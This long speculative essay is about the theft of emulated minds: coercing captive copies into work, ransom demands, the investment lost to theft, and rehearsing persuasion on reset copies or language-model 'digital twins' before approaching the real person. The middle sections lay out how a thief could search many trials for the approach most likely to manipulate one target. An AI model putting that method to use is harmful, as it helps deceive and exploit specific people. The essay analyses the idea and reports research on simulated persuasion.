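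A thief who has stolen a copy of an auditor can force her to do work that he can check. He can slip twenty false invoices into a pile of five hundred and see whether she finds them, but he can't test her this way on a fraud that nobody has thought of. If she notices something odd in an account that nobody asked her to open, she can say nothing, and he won't know what he has missed. He might catch her by giving the same work to another copy, who believes she is at her desk in the bank, and comparing the results. This works well for detecting slacking but less well for sabotage, because a saboteur needs to hide only one error, and the second copy may overlook it too.

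Jobs that depend on trust are even harder to force. A captive lawyer could use a call to a client to alert the police, so the thief has to inspect everything that leaves the machine. He can sell a captive's designs, translations or calculations, but he can hardly let her negotiate or manage someone's money. He also has to hide who did the work, so he cannot charge for her reputation.

A stolen copy is harder to watch when it runs fast. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, pointed out that a human who checks once a day on ordinary fast ems would leave them alone for three or four of their years at a time, much like the owner of a ship on a very long voyage. But a thief can pause the copy at the end of each task and read the results later. McCluskey's objection applies mainly to managers and others whose work is a long series of decisions that an outsider can't judge one by one.

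Resetting the copy also has a drawback here that it didn't have in an interrogation. When a reader suggested switching ems off after every task, Hanson replied in the comments on Econlib that workers in many jobs keep learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. A thief who resets his chip designer every evening gets a fresh, unsuspecting worker, but she has never seen yesterday's problem. If he lets her remember, she improves, but she also has time to work out where she is.

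### Learning how to start a copy

Caplan and Hanson both discuss ems who know that somebody owns them. For many kinds of work, the thief can keep the copy from finding out that it is owned, and so doesn't have to consider using pain.

Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, describes this in his 2021 short story "Lena". The story is written as a dry encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, a 2031 scan of a researcher called Miguel Acevedo and the first brain scan that anyone could run. Nearly all later scans wake in confusion and then terror, and their operators have to put them through a procedure before they will cooperate. MMAcevedo wakes up pleased, because Acevedo was scanned before people knew what would happen to uploads and so had no reason to be afraid.

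Operators have also learned to tell it that the date is the second quarter of 2033, which gets the best results. An earlier date makes it suspicious, because its surroundings are too good for the technology of the time. If they say it is the 2040s, it wants to hear about politics. On menial jobs it starts well, but the quality of its work drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and about a hundred hours later it rebels. An operator can avoid this by starting a fresh copy at hour 200. The real Acevedo eventually wants every copy deleted, but this doesn't change what happens to any of them.

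"Lena" is fiction and is not evidence of how a real emulation would behave, but the method requires only the ability to reset and copy an emulation. A thief could test a thousand opening speeches, each on a separate copy for an hour, using a thousand subjective hours in total. If he then used the best speech on 10,000 copies that worked 100 hours each, the search would have added 0.1% to the million hours of work.

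It would be even easier in the world Hanson expects, where most em work is done by *spurs*, copies made for one short task and then ended or retired. Many of these tasks would take about a subjective hour. Ruth would be used to waking up as a spur, so a captive copy that woke to a stack of accounts and an hour to check them would think it was an ordinary morning. The plan fails if the work looks wrong, for instance if the accounts belong to a bank she has never heard of.

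This also weakens Hanson's reply to Caplan about docility. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that owners would put docility above everything else only if ems rebelled often and caused heavy losses, and that such a world would favour free workers anyway. But if a captive rebels, a thief loses only the work done since the last snapshot. He needs a person who stays willing for as long as the task takes, even if that person isn't docile.

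A mind could prepare for theft by deciding in advance whom it will work for. In another piece of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), an upload publishes the terms on which any copy of him will cooperate. He will work off the cost of running him if he has a fair chance of paying it back or of being freed, if nobody tortures him, and if he can contact outsiders. The person running a copy can slow it down or delete it, so each copy keeps the bargain to give that person a reason to leave it running. A record of kept promises also makes it more likely that at least one copy survives permanently. No thief could safely allow contact with outsiders, so a copy that held to these terms would refuse to work for a thief. The thief's best response would be to impersonate an outsider, and he could practise this as often as he liked.

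### A hostage who is also at home

Hanson's review also lists a "ransom" approach, in which owners profited by selling slaves' freedom to them or to their friends and relatives. It worked because whoever paid could see the person go free.

In Greg Egan's story "A Kidnapping" (1995), hackers tell a man that they are holding his wife. She is safe at home, but they have a digital copy of her and want money. She thinks he should ignore them, and tears up a portrait of herself to show him that it doesn't hurt her. She has never had her brain scanned, so he can't understand where the copy came from. The hackers had in fact stolen a scan of *him* and built the copy from his memories of her. In the end he pays, on condition that they halt the simulation and hand it over to him after his death.

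The hostage in the story is a model made from the husband's impressions of his wife, not an emulation, and he pays anyway. A thief needs a faithful copy to extract real passwords, but whether someone pays a ransom depends on what they can bear to believe. A thief with a poor copy, or only a convincing recording, could make the same demand.

An ordinary kidnapper threatens to kill the hostage, but many ems might not be troubled by a threat to delete a short-lived copy. Hanson expects them to regard the end of such a copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves. Ruth would instead fear that the thief will keep her copy running, and she would be paying the ransom to have it deleted.

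### What the payment buys

Nobody can prove to Ruth that it has stopped. The thief can send her a film of a disk being wiped, but he may have kept the file elsewhere. He can prove that he has the file by letting the copy answer a question only Ruth could answer, but he has no way to prove that he no longer has it. If he shows her one copy resting comfortably, there may be others that he hasn't shown her.

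Companies that pay criminals to delete stolen data have the same problem. In December 2024 a hacker stole data on tens of millions of pupils and teachers from PowerSchool, an American firm whose software holds school records. PowerSchool paid the hacker and received a video that was supposed to show the files being deleted. In May 2025 schools in Canada and the United States began receiving new demands, and PowerSchool said the data samples matched the data stolen in December.

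Even a large gang, which needs future victims to believe its promises, may keep stolen data after a victim pays. LockBit was among the biggest ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and often threaten to publish them as well. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. A thief's partners may also keep the data. UnitedHealth, which owns the American payments firm Change Healthcare, paid $22 million after an attack that same month. A hacker who claimed to have carried it out complained that the gang had kept his share and said he still had the data. Within weeks a second gang was asking for money.

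We can't work out from these cases how often criminals cheat, because a gang that deletes a file as promised leaves nothing to discover. The cases do suggest that reputation restrains gangs when victims can check what they paid for. A victim who buys the key to locked files finds out at once whether it opens them, so a gang that sells bad keys will soon lose its customers. But nobody learns that a gang kept a file until the police find it, so until then the gang loses nothing by keeping it.

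An em's family can use the same distinction to judge when a ransom might be worth paying. If the thief has destroyed Ruth and all her backups and holds the last snapshot, her family can pay to get it back, then start it and talk to her. He may have kept a copy, but they have what they most wanted. If Ruth is still alive and they are paying him to delete a stolen copy, they get only his promise that he has deleted it.

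A captive mind is in one way worse to leave with a criminal than stolen records. Once he has published the records, he has nothing left to threaten, but he can hurt a copy, reset it, and hurt it again next year, so his tenth demand is as strong as his first. Paying may still stop the torture for a while, because torture uses machine time and a thief who only wants money has no reason to torture a copy whose family has just paid. But he can demand more later, and the payment has shown him that the family is willing to pay.

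### When refusing works

Ruth might announce in advance that she will never pay for a copy. A thief who is after money compares the cost of making the threat, *c*, with the ransom *R* multiplied by the chance *p* that somebody pays it, and goes ahead only if

*pR* > *c*.

If he believes her, *p* is zero and he has no reason to make the threat. But if it costs him $100 to run a copy for an afternoon and send the recording, and he is asking for $1 million, the threat is worth making whenever its chance of success is better than one in 10,000. Ruth's policy therefore has to be almost completely believable, and the thief can test whether she means it on his copies of her.

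The policy also has to cover everyone who loves her. The wife in Egan's story has the right policy, but the hackers write to her husband instead. An em is more vulnerable, since she may have thousands of clan members who share her childhood memories and her horror at the recording, and the ransom demand works if any one of them gives in. A clan could protect itself by putting its money where no single member can spend it on a ransom, and by letting everyone know this.

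Refusing to pay a ransom deters only a thief who wants money. Someone who hates Ruth, or who enjoys cruelty, wants to hurt the copy, and neither paying him nor refusing to pay gives him a reason to stop. A thief who wants an auditor more than a ransom will put the copy to work whatever Ruth's family says.

The hardest case is a thief with many victims. Suppose he holds copies from a hundred families and the first refuses to pay. Torturing that copy earns him nothing from its own family, but publishing a recording of the torture may persuade some of the other ninety-nine to pay. If this costs him $100 and brings in one more ransom of a million dollars, he has a strong incentive to do it. He gains nothing this way if all hundred families are known to refuse. Refusing would therefore protect everyone if every family did it, but it can endanger the first family's copy while others might still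 pay.

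## Could trials on many copies teach a thief to persuade the original?

A captive copy can't give a thief everything, even if it is willing. The free Ruth is still the bank's auditor, so only she can approve the accounts or let a stranger into the building. To get her help, the thief has to persuade her, and he can practise on the copy first.

Suppose the thief wants Ruth to approve a payment to a company he controls. He starts her copy at its desk and has an actor phone it, posing as a supplier in trouble. The copy politely refuses. The thief writes down what it said and resets it, and this time the supplier mentions a sick child. He then tries flattery, a forged email from Ruth's manager and an offer of money, resetting the copy before each attempt. When he runs out of ideas, he tries on Ruth the approach that worked best on the copy.

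An ordinary con artist can't keep trying stories on Ruth, because she would remember him. If his first story fails, she will be on her guard against the second and may have warned the bank. He can try the story on thousands of strangers, as email scammers do, but that only teaches him what works on people in general. By testing stories on copies of Ruth, the thief learns what works on her in particular, and the original Ruth has still never heard of him.

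The thief can rehearse a whole conversation as well as an opening line. If he saves a snapshot after each of the copy's replies, he can return to any point and try a different line. With ten exchanges and ten possible lines at each, there are ten billion possible scripts, but choosing the best line at each step takes only a hundred trials, though he may miss a script that starts badly and ends well. If Ruth runs at human speed, he could keep rehearsing while he talks to her. During a ten-second pause, a copy running a thousand times faster lives through almost three hours, which is enough to test about 160 one-minute replies.

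Hanson describes an honest version of rehearsed persuasion, though it is not among the four fears in his chapter summary. Two ems each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, a "safe", which lets out only a single yes or no. One copy tells the other something confidential, and the answer shows the second em that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". People would use such a safe only if they expected to react as their copies do, and the thief relies on Ruth reacting as her copies do, but without her consent.

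### What the best of a thousand tries is worth

Here is a simple model of the thief's gain, invented for illustration rather than taken from the literature. Suppose that approaches to Ruth vary in strength along a bell curve, so that most are about average and very strong ones are rare. Measure strength in standard deviations above the average. Each approach has one strength with the copy, *x*, and another with Ruth, *y*, and *r* is the correlation between them. Then

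*y* = *rx* + √(1 − *r*²) *z*,

where *z* is a random draw from the same bell curve and stands for everything in Ruth's response that the copy's response doesn't reveal. If *r* is 1, whatever works on the copy works equally well on Ruth. If *r* is 0, the trials tell the thief nothing.

The thief tries *n* approaches on the copy and keeps the strongest. Its average strength with the copy is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve, which is about 1.5 for ten tries, 2.5 for a hundred, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Its average strength with Ruth is *r* times that. For the best of a thousand, the average drops from 3.2 with the copy to 2.6 with Ruth if *r* is 0.8, and to about 1 if *r* is 0.3.

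Now suppose Ruth will agree only to an approach that is at least two standard deviations better than average. An untested approach then works about 2% of the time. The table gives the chance that the thief's best approach works on her.

| Approaches tried on the copy | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
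| 1,000 | 8% | 14% | 33% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 29% | 69% | over 99% |

A single copy running at a thousand times human speed could complete a thousand one-hour trials in an hour, provided that whoever talks to it can keep up. A thousand such copies could complete a million trials in the same time. But extra trials help less and less. At *r* = 0.3, going from a thousand to a million raises the thief's chance of success from 14% to 29% and multiplies his costs by a thousand. He would do slightly better with a thousand trials if he could raise *r* to 0.5.

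The table also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. A thousand rewordings of the same sad story will mostly succeed or fail together. If any two approaches have a correlation of *c*, the expected gain from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.9, the best of a thousand rewordings scores about 1.0 on the copy, which is worse than the best of ten unrelated ideas. So the thief needs different ideas, his own or an AI's, more than he needs computing power.

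### Why Ruth may not react as her copy did

Even a perfect emulation would not give the thief an *r* of 1, because people don't always react the same way twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 American adults answer the same questions two weeks apart. The participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of items from a standard social survey. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.90 for their choices in games played for money and 0.95 for their personality scores. These correlations are across people, whereas *r* is across different approaches to one person, so they are only a rough guide. But they make an *r* of about 0.8 seem possible for a good emulation and a snapshot a few weeks old.

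Some of this inconsistency is momentary. Ruth may turn down on a bad day what she would accept on a good one. The thief can average out the copy's moods by testing each approach several times from slightly different starting points, but he can't control Ruth's mood on the day. Suppose her reactions to the same approach on two different days correlate at 0.5. One trial of each approach then gives him an *r* of 0.5 at best, and many trials of each can raise it to about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. If he can run a thousand trials, testing 250 approaches four times each works better than testing a thousand approaches once. On the model's assumptions, the winning approach's expected strength with Ruth is 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

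Drift lowers *r* further, and repeating the trials doesn't help, because every copy starts from the same out-of-date snapshot. If Ruth has quarrelled with her manager since the snapshot, an appeal in the manager's name may persuade the copy but annoy Ruth. The thief could tell the copy about the quarrel if he knew of it. He could also let the copy live through a few staged months, but they would differ from the months Ruth actually lived through.

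How quickly drift becomes a problem depends on how fast Ruth herself runs. Hanson expects a typical working em to run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed she lives nearly three years in one calendar day, so a thief who steals a snapshot on Monday and calls on Tuesday reaches someone who has changed a great deal. Running the copy fast gives him no advantage if the original runs just as fast. He has to run many copies in parallel instead, and he can no longer rehearse his next line during her pauses. But Hanson thinks minds become less flexible with experience, and he expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, so Ruth may drift less per year of her life.

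How well an approach transfers from the copies to Ruth also depends on the setting. A written approach should transfer fairly well, because Ruth would read the same email the copies did. A face-to-face meeting depends on the actor's manner that day and on whatever happened to Ruth just before it. It can also be interrupted by a colleague walking in, which the thief can't reproduce in his trials even if he reproduces her office.

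Ruth can also ask someone for advice, which the copy can't do unless the thief has stolen the adviser as well or can find someone to play him. If Ruth mentions the odd payment to a colleague who would talk her out of it half the time, the best approach's chance of success at *r* = 0.8 falls from 81% to about 40%. The thief will therefore prefer approaches that make her decide at once or keep the matter secret, and he can test which excuse for secrecy the copy finds most natural.

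If Ruth knows about the theft, she differs from the copy in a way the thief can't easily remove. Her copy took the supplier's call on what it thought was an ordinary day, while she now wonders how a stranger knows so much about her. The thief can try to correct for this by telling the copy that somebody has stolen a snapshot of Ruth and may be practising on it. But a copy that hears this will wonder whether it is the stolen one, and unlike Ruth, it can't check by leaving the building and seeing that the city is there. It may then refuse everything, or agree to anything in the hope of being treated well. The thief would learn little from either response about Ruth, who can use her knowledge of the theft to guard against him.

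The thief may also be able to target other members of Ruth's clan. If they work at fifty banks, he can use the approach he developed on her snapshot on all of them without running more trials. They share her childhood and much of her character, but each has lived a separate life since they split, so *r* will be lower for most of them than for Ruth. As soon as one of them recognises the trick, she can warn the rest.

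### When there is nothing to find

There may be some things that no sequence of words would get a real person to do, such as poisoning the water supply. The model leaves out this possibility because it uses a bell curve, which has no upper end. However much Ruth resists in the model, one approach in a thousand, or in a billion, will be strong enough, and a thief with enough machines will find it. Persuading her also might not be enough in practice. Even if she were willing to approve any payment he liked, the bank might require a second signature.

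The thief can at least learn from the trials when to give up. If a thousand different approaches all fail on the copy, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand approaches of that sort would work on it. He has learned that Ruth is a bad target without contacting her, and he can move on to someone else. An ordinary briber has to find this out by making the offer and risking arrest.

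The thief can also make the request smaller. A copy that would never approve a false payment may still confirm which day the real payments go out. If he can test requests as freely as arguments, he may get more by looking for the most useful request Ruth would agree to than by looking for an argument that would make her agree to the worst one.

### Practising on language models that stand in for people

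Nobody can measure *r* for an emulation, but researchers have measured how well language models stand in for particular people. Such a stand-in, often called a "digital twin", is an ordinary language model that is given a description of someone, such as a questionnaire or an interview transcript, and asked to answer as that person would. Every twin in a study uses the same underlying model, and only the description differs. Like a model trained on somebody's diary, a twin has to guess at whatever the description leaves out, which an emulation wouldn't have to do. A twin's failure is therefore little evidence of how an emulation would do, though a success suggests that a thief might not need a stolen brain.

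*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes the first large test, which Park's team reported in 2024. Twins built from interviews with participants matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with newer models. Twins given both a two-hour interview and a set of survey answers now get 72.8% of the answers right, which is about 92% of the rate at which people match their own answers. But guessing the most common answer to every question gets 59.3% right, so most of a twin's score requires no knowledge of the individual.

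Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University found a much weaker match in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20. Twins given all the answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins given only facts such as age, education and political party, and 62.9% for random answers. The twins' responses were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Newer models didn't do much better, and the best set-up reached a correlation of 0.23.

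Park and colleagues got the opposite result on this last point. Their most detailed twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because these twins used a later model and had read long interviews, and the questions came from a well-known survey. But even these twins were no better at predicting what a person would do in games for real money than twins that knew only demographic facts, which is discouraging for a thief who wants to know Ruth's price.

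Putting Peng's 0.20 straight into the table above would be a mistake, because it measures whether people who score high on a question have twins that also score high. The thief needs to know whether the arguments that work better on the copy also work better on the person it was copied from. A twin could be wrong about how suspicious Ruth is and still rank ten arguments in the right order.

Park's team has one roughly relevant result, though it is about groups. They ran five published experiments on the participants and on the twins, including one on how a person's apparent intentions affect blame. The twins exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of about five. That wouldn't matter to a thief who only needs to know which approach works best, and the twins did well at that, since their effect sizes had a 0.92 correlation with the real ones. However, the correlation covers only five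 experiments, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced the famous result that people tend to stick with the default option, but didn't show the effect in a new version of the test.

### Does the best argument for the stand-in win over the person?

The closest test of what the thief needs is an Austrian study, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). In it, 391 people in Britain read three Reddit comments on each of three topics: a universal basic income, settling football matches by penalty shoot-out, and weight-loss drugs. They gave their opinions before and after reading, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using the person's age, job, personality scores and starting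 opinion.

The models' rankings were almost uncorrelated with the people's, with an average rank correlation between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. If *r* is zero, the best of a million tries is no better than the first. However, this test measured which comments people called convincing, and a comment can change someone's mind even if they don't call it convincing. The descriptions also gave the models little to work with apart from the starting opinion, since Pohl and colleagues found that age, education and personality scarcely predicted how the real participants changed their minds.

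The participants in this study disagreed a great deal about the comments, and some ranked first a comment that others ranked last. The models gave much the same ranking whoever they were playing. So people do seem to differ in which arguments convince them, and a real emulation that contained the cause of those differences would give a thief information that a language model can't.

Twins become somewhat useful when they have more information about each person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The twin was given seven of a smoker's ratings and predicted the other three. On a five-point scale, it got the exact rating right a little under half the time and the general direction right in 66% to 75% of cases.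 The researchers then picked the messages with the highest predicted scores, as the thief would. Real smokers had rated these messages higher than a random selection, though lower than messages picked using the real ratings. The difference was less than half a point. The smokers only rated how helpful the messages seemed, so the study doesn't show whether the chosen messages would help anyone stop smoking.

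Trials on copies can also lead a thief to choose the wrong method. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, wrote programs to persuade people to leave their homes ahead of a wildfire. They tested three programs on simulated residents and then on human volunteers playing the same residents.

| Program | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | Human role-players who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
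| Language model with no examples | 81% | 74% |
| Language model that looks up past dialogues | 78% | 68% |
| DiPS, which changes its style of persuasion as the talk goes on | 63% | 79% |

Someone who relied on the simulation would have rejected the program that did best with humans. Each program had only about 30 simulated conversations, so chance could account for much of the reversal. The simulated residents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

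A third problem is that simulated people are too patient. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used records of 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the start of a conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the model's messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who didn't, its messages showed resistance only about half as often as the real ones (13.5% against 25.1%) and showed the customer considering the purchase almost twice as often. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the model that it was allowed to lose interest hardly helped, because it then made the wrong customers lose interest. This is one author's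 preprint, and a language model also sorted the messages into "resisting" and "considering". But the result fits with *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which reports that language models change their answers more readily than people do when they see what others think.

An emulation of Ruth wouldn't have a language model's training in being helpful, so it should be as capable of boredom as she is. But the thief could accidentally make the copy sit through arguments that Ruth would cut short, for example by putting it in a staged office with no way to hang up the phone. To avoid this, he has to let the copy end the conversation and count that as a failed attempt.

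*Ψ-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. An AI persuader debated people and simulated people built from the participants' descriptions of themselves, and an AI judge gave the persuader similar scores with both. This shows that practice against a stand-in can give a fair idea of how persuasive someone is overall. But a thief would also need the stand-in to show which of several approaches works best, and similar average scores don't establish that. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) leaves to future work whether persuaders trained on simulated people also succeed with real ones. It warns that a faithful simulation of a target would help people manipulate others.

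### How much there is to gain from knowing the person

Stealing a copy of Ruth to learn how to persuade her is worthwhile only if knowing her in particular adds much to knowing how to persuade people in general. The evidence on this is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it knew some facts about its opponent, and other large studies in which tailoring messages to the individual added little to a good general message. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tried personalisation.

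In a large recent trial, AI persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders did while using the same general strategy on everyone, which was to supply a lot of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, elite debaters by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's writing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching.

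Two parts of this trial resemble the thief's method. To find the best amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. These winners moved their partners by 7.2 points, 2.5 more than ordinary people, although they also had more practice and better pay. So picking the best persuaders helped, but it didn't bring them close to the AI. Later, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their average then rose by one point, which could easily be chance. But none of them had practised on a copy of the person they were about to meet.

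The tournament and the coaching suggest that the value of the best approach depends on how much approaches differ, as well as on *r* and *n*. The bell-curve model leaves this out. Pooled across the trial's groups of human persuaders, the estimated standard deviation between individuals in the same group was only about 0.7 points. If the thief's approaches differed that little, the best of a thousand would beat the average by about 2.3 points even if *r* were 1. But the 0.7-point figure is based on each persuader's average effect over many listeners. The differences between approaches may be far larger for a single listener, as the disagreement among Pohl's rankings suggests. Nobody has measured those differences, though a thief with an emulation could do so in an afternoon.

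Changing an opinion about policy is also much easier than getting someone to betray an employer. The trial did include one real decision, in which people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. That is a large difference, but Ruth would have to risk her job to help a thief, which is much more to ask than a donation of up to £1 to charity.

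The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If Ruth is like these volunteers, a thief who wants to turn her against the bank permanently would have to keep contacting her. Each contact would give her another chance to grow suspicious and make his snapshot slightly more out of date. He would do better to ask for a single payment that she can approve while he is still on the phone.

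## What is lost when a trained mind is stolen?

Whoever paid to train Ruth was counting on her copies' earnings, and can lose a lot of money once a thief has copies too.

### Why anyone pays to train an em

Training an accountant today produces one accountant, but an em's training carries over to every copy. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, therefore expected most kinds of work to have only a few sources of trained ems. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, for example, Google fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one excellent programmer. An investor can afford to spend far more on that one mind than an employer spends on a trainee today.

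The investor will probably also pay to train some people who fail. Hanson expects ems to want workers who all perform alike but trainees who vary a great deal, presumably because an employer can copy the best trainee and ignore the rest. If an investor pays to train ten auditors and only Ruth turns out to be brilliant, a thief who steals her mind takes the one valuable result of training all ten.

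The owner recovers the cost of training through a premium, the amount by which the price of skilled work exceeds the cost of running the em who does it. Ordinary em labour earns little premium because competition pushes wages close to the cost of the hardware. In 1994 Hanson suggested that a family of uploads might control its prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make. The family loses that control once someone outside it has a copy. A thief has no training to pay for, so he can charge less than the owner and still profit from forced labour.

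### How much theft the investment can survive

Here is an example with invented figures. Training Ruth costs $10 million. Her owner hires out 10,000 copies, and each earns $500 a year above its running cost, so together they bring in $5 million a year and repay the training in two years. Now suppose that at the end of each year there is a chance *p* that someone steals a snapshot, and that a theft ends the premium for good. The owner then collects the premium for 1/*p* years on average. Ignoring interest, the training is worthwhile only if

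$5 million × 1/*p* > $10 million,

which means that *p* must be below one half. If thieves strike at the start of the year instead, the limit is one third.

An owner could easily keep the yearly risk of theft below one half if the snapshot were stored in a single vault. But 10,000 copies of Ruth are at work, perhaps on hundreds of customers' machines, and the theft of any one ends the premium for all. If the risks are independent, the owner has to keep the risk to each copy below about one in 14,000 a year.

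Training that takes a long time to pay for itself is the most vulnerable to theft. Without interest, the highest yearly risk *p* at which training still breaks even is one divided by the number of years it takes to recover the cost, so the limit for a ten-year investment is 10%. Interest lowers the limit by the yearly interest rate. At 10% interest, Ruth's limit drops from 50% to 40%, and the ten-year investment would break even only if there were no risk of theft.

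Hanson's em economy doubles every few weeks, so a year is far too long a unit for it. Investors would want their money back in weeks, but the arithmetic is the same. If Ruth's copies repaid her training in two weeks, the training could still be worth funding at a risk of theft of up to one half per week.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a single theft ends the premium. If a theft only halved it, and the skill stayed useful for ten years, Ruth's copies would earn $25 million even if the theft happened on the first day. A thief who sells discreetly to protect his own price also leaves the owner some of the premium. Publishing the snapshot would hurt the owner much more, because everyone willing to run a stolen mind could then compete, and the price would fall towards the cost of running a copy.

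### What owners would do about it

Owners who expected thefts would choose skills that quickly earn back the cost of training. Ruth might train for two years instead of twenty and have a short career in each speciality before moving on to the next. Hiring out more copies before a thief turns up would not leave the owner better off if every copy adds its own risk, because doubling the number of copies doubles the income but roughly halves the time until the first theft.

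Secrecy would help more. The owner could keep every copy of Ruth on its own machines and sell customers only her finished reports, or let her meet them in virtual reality. Hanson estimates that ems running at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably, so for meetings at that speed the owner would need a secure building near every group of clients.

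Customers could also insist on certified copies. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, and a copy of Ruth without one would struggle to find an employer. The thief could then sell only work that customers accept without asking who did it.

### Who is left with the debt

If Ruth owns herself, she may have borrowed to pay for her training. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload might agree to be copied even if the copy started life owing money for its own brain and body, as long as the copy could expect to earn enough. In the example, each of the 10,000 copies would owe another $1,000 for training. If a theft ends the premium after one year, each copy has repaid $500 of that, still owes $500, and earns only enough to keep running. In Hanson's account, a copy that runs out of money faces eviction from its brain and body. So a legitimate copy of Ruth could lose her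 hardware because someone stole another copy, unless the lender writes off the debt.

An investor who owns a share of Ruth's earnings is safer than she is, because he can buy small shares in a hundred different minds. Ruth can't spread her risk this way, since all her income comes from her own mind. Hanson suggested the loan might work more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. A clan could also protect her, because Hanson expects clans to act as units of finance and liability. Members in other trades could then cover the auditors' debts, though this would hardly help a clan whose members nearly all live off the same skill.

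Caplan rejects the idea that ems would have finances, writing in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* that in his scenario "Humans own ems, ems own nothing". The human owner would then bear the whole financial loss. Ruth would have no debt and no money at stake, but she would still have reason to fear being copied.

Theft also raises the price honest customers pay. In a competitive market, owners would charge just enough to cover training, interest and the expected losses from theft. With interest at 10%, Ruth's owner needs a premium of $100 a year from each copy if there is no risk of theft, and $200 if the yearly chance of theft is 10%.

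### Minds that anyone may copy

Some ems might give up the premium voluntarily. Hanson expects "open-source lovers", romantic partners whom anyone may run, and thinks they would set a minimum standard for everyone's relationships. In a more private version from Slate Star Codex, a nightclub singer gives her boyfriend her source code when he takes a job that runs a hundred times faster than hers. He can pay to run a fast copy of her whenever he is lonely.

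An auditor could have commercial reasons to do the same. Ruth might publish a three-year-old snapshot as an advertisement and charge for the current one. She might also charge for a signature that only a certified copy can give, because a bank that relies on an audit wants someone to hold responsible if the audit is wrong. Hanson noted in 1994 that large numbers of standardised workers might find it easier to build a reputation, and free copies would make Ruth's work known faster than expensive ones. She would still need an income. Hanson argued that uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply at first but later lose out to those who copied for profit.

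Stolen copies do much less for her reputation, because the thief has to hide whose work he is selling. Econlib's *Everyone take copies* describes an experiment in which players made coloured discs that others could copy. The makers rarely got paid directly, but a disc's colour always showed who had made it. A thief's customers would have no such way to tell whose work they were buying.

The players also didn't regard copying as theft. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Video on You Wouldn't Steal a Car*, they often told one another to stop taking seeds, which the owner lost, but never to stop copying discs. One player explained, "cuz if u give a disc u still keep it". If most people think this way, the moral outrage Hanson expects over mind theft will be about the captives, and the investor will get little sympathy.

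Part of what the owner loses also goes to other people. If someone publishes Ruth's snapshot and her owner can no longer charge a premium of $5 million a year, her existing customers save that $5 million, and small firms that could never afford her can now use her. Leaving aside what happens to the captives, the public loses only if nobody trains another mind like hers.

### Does copying stop people from investing?

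Piracy affected investment in music and film differently. File-sharing cut into record sales after Napster opened in 1999, yet the economist Joel Waldfogel found in 2012 that the quality of new music had not declined, judging by critics' lists and by what people went on buying and playing. Recording and distributing music had also become much cheaper, so musicians could manage on less. Indian film-makers fared worse after 1985, when video recorders and cable television let people watch films without paying. *Piracy and New Product Creation*, by Rahul Telang and Waldfogel (2018), found that revenue for comparable films fell by a third to a half, and that the number of new films, which had been growing steadily, dropped.

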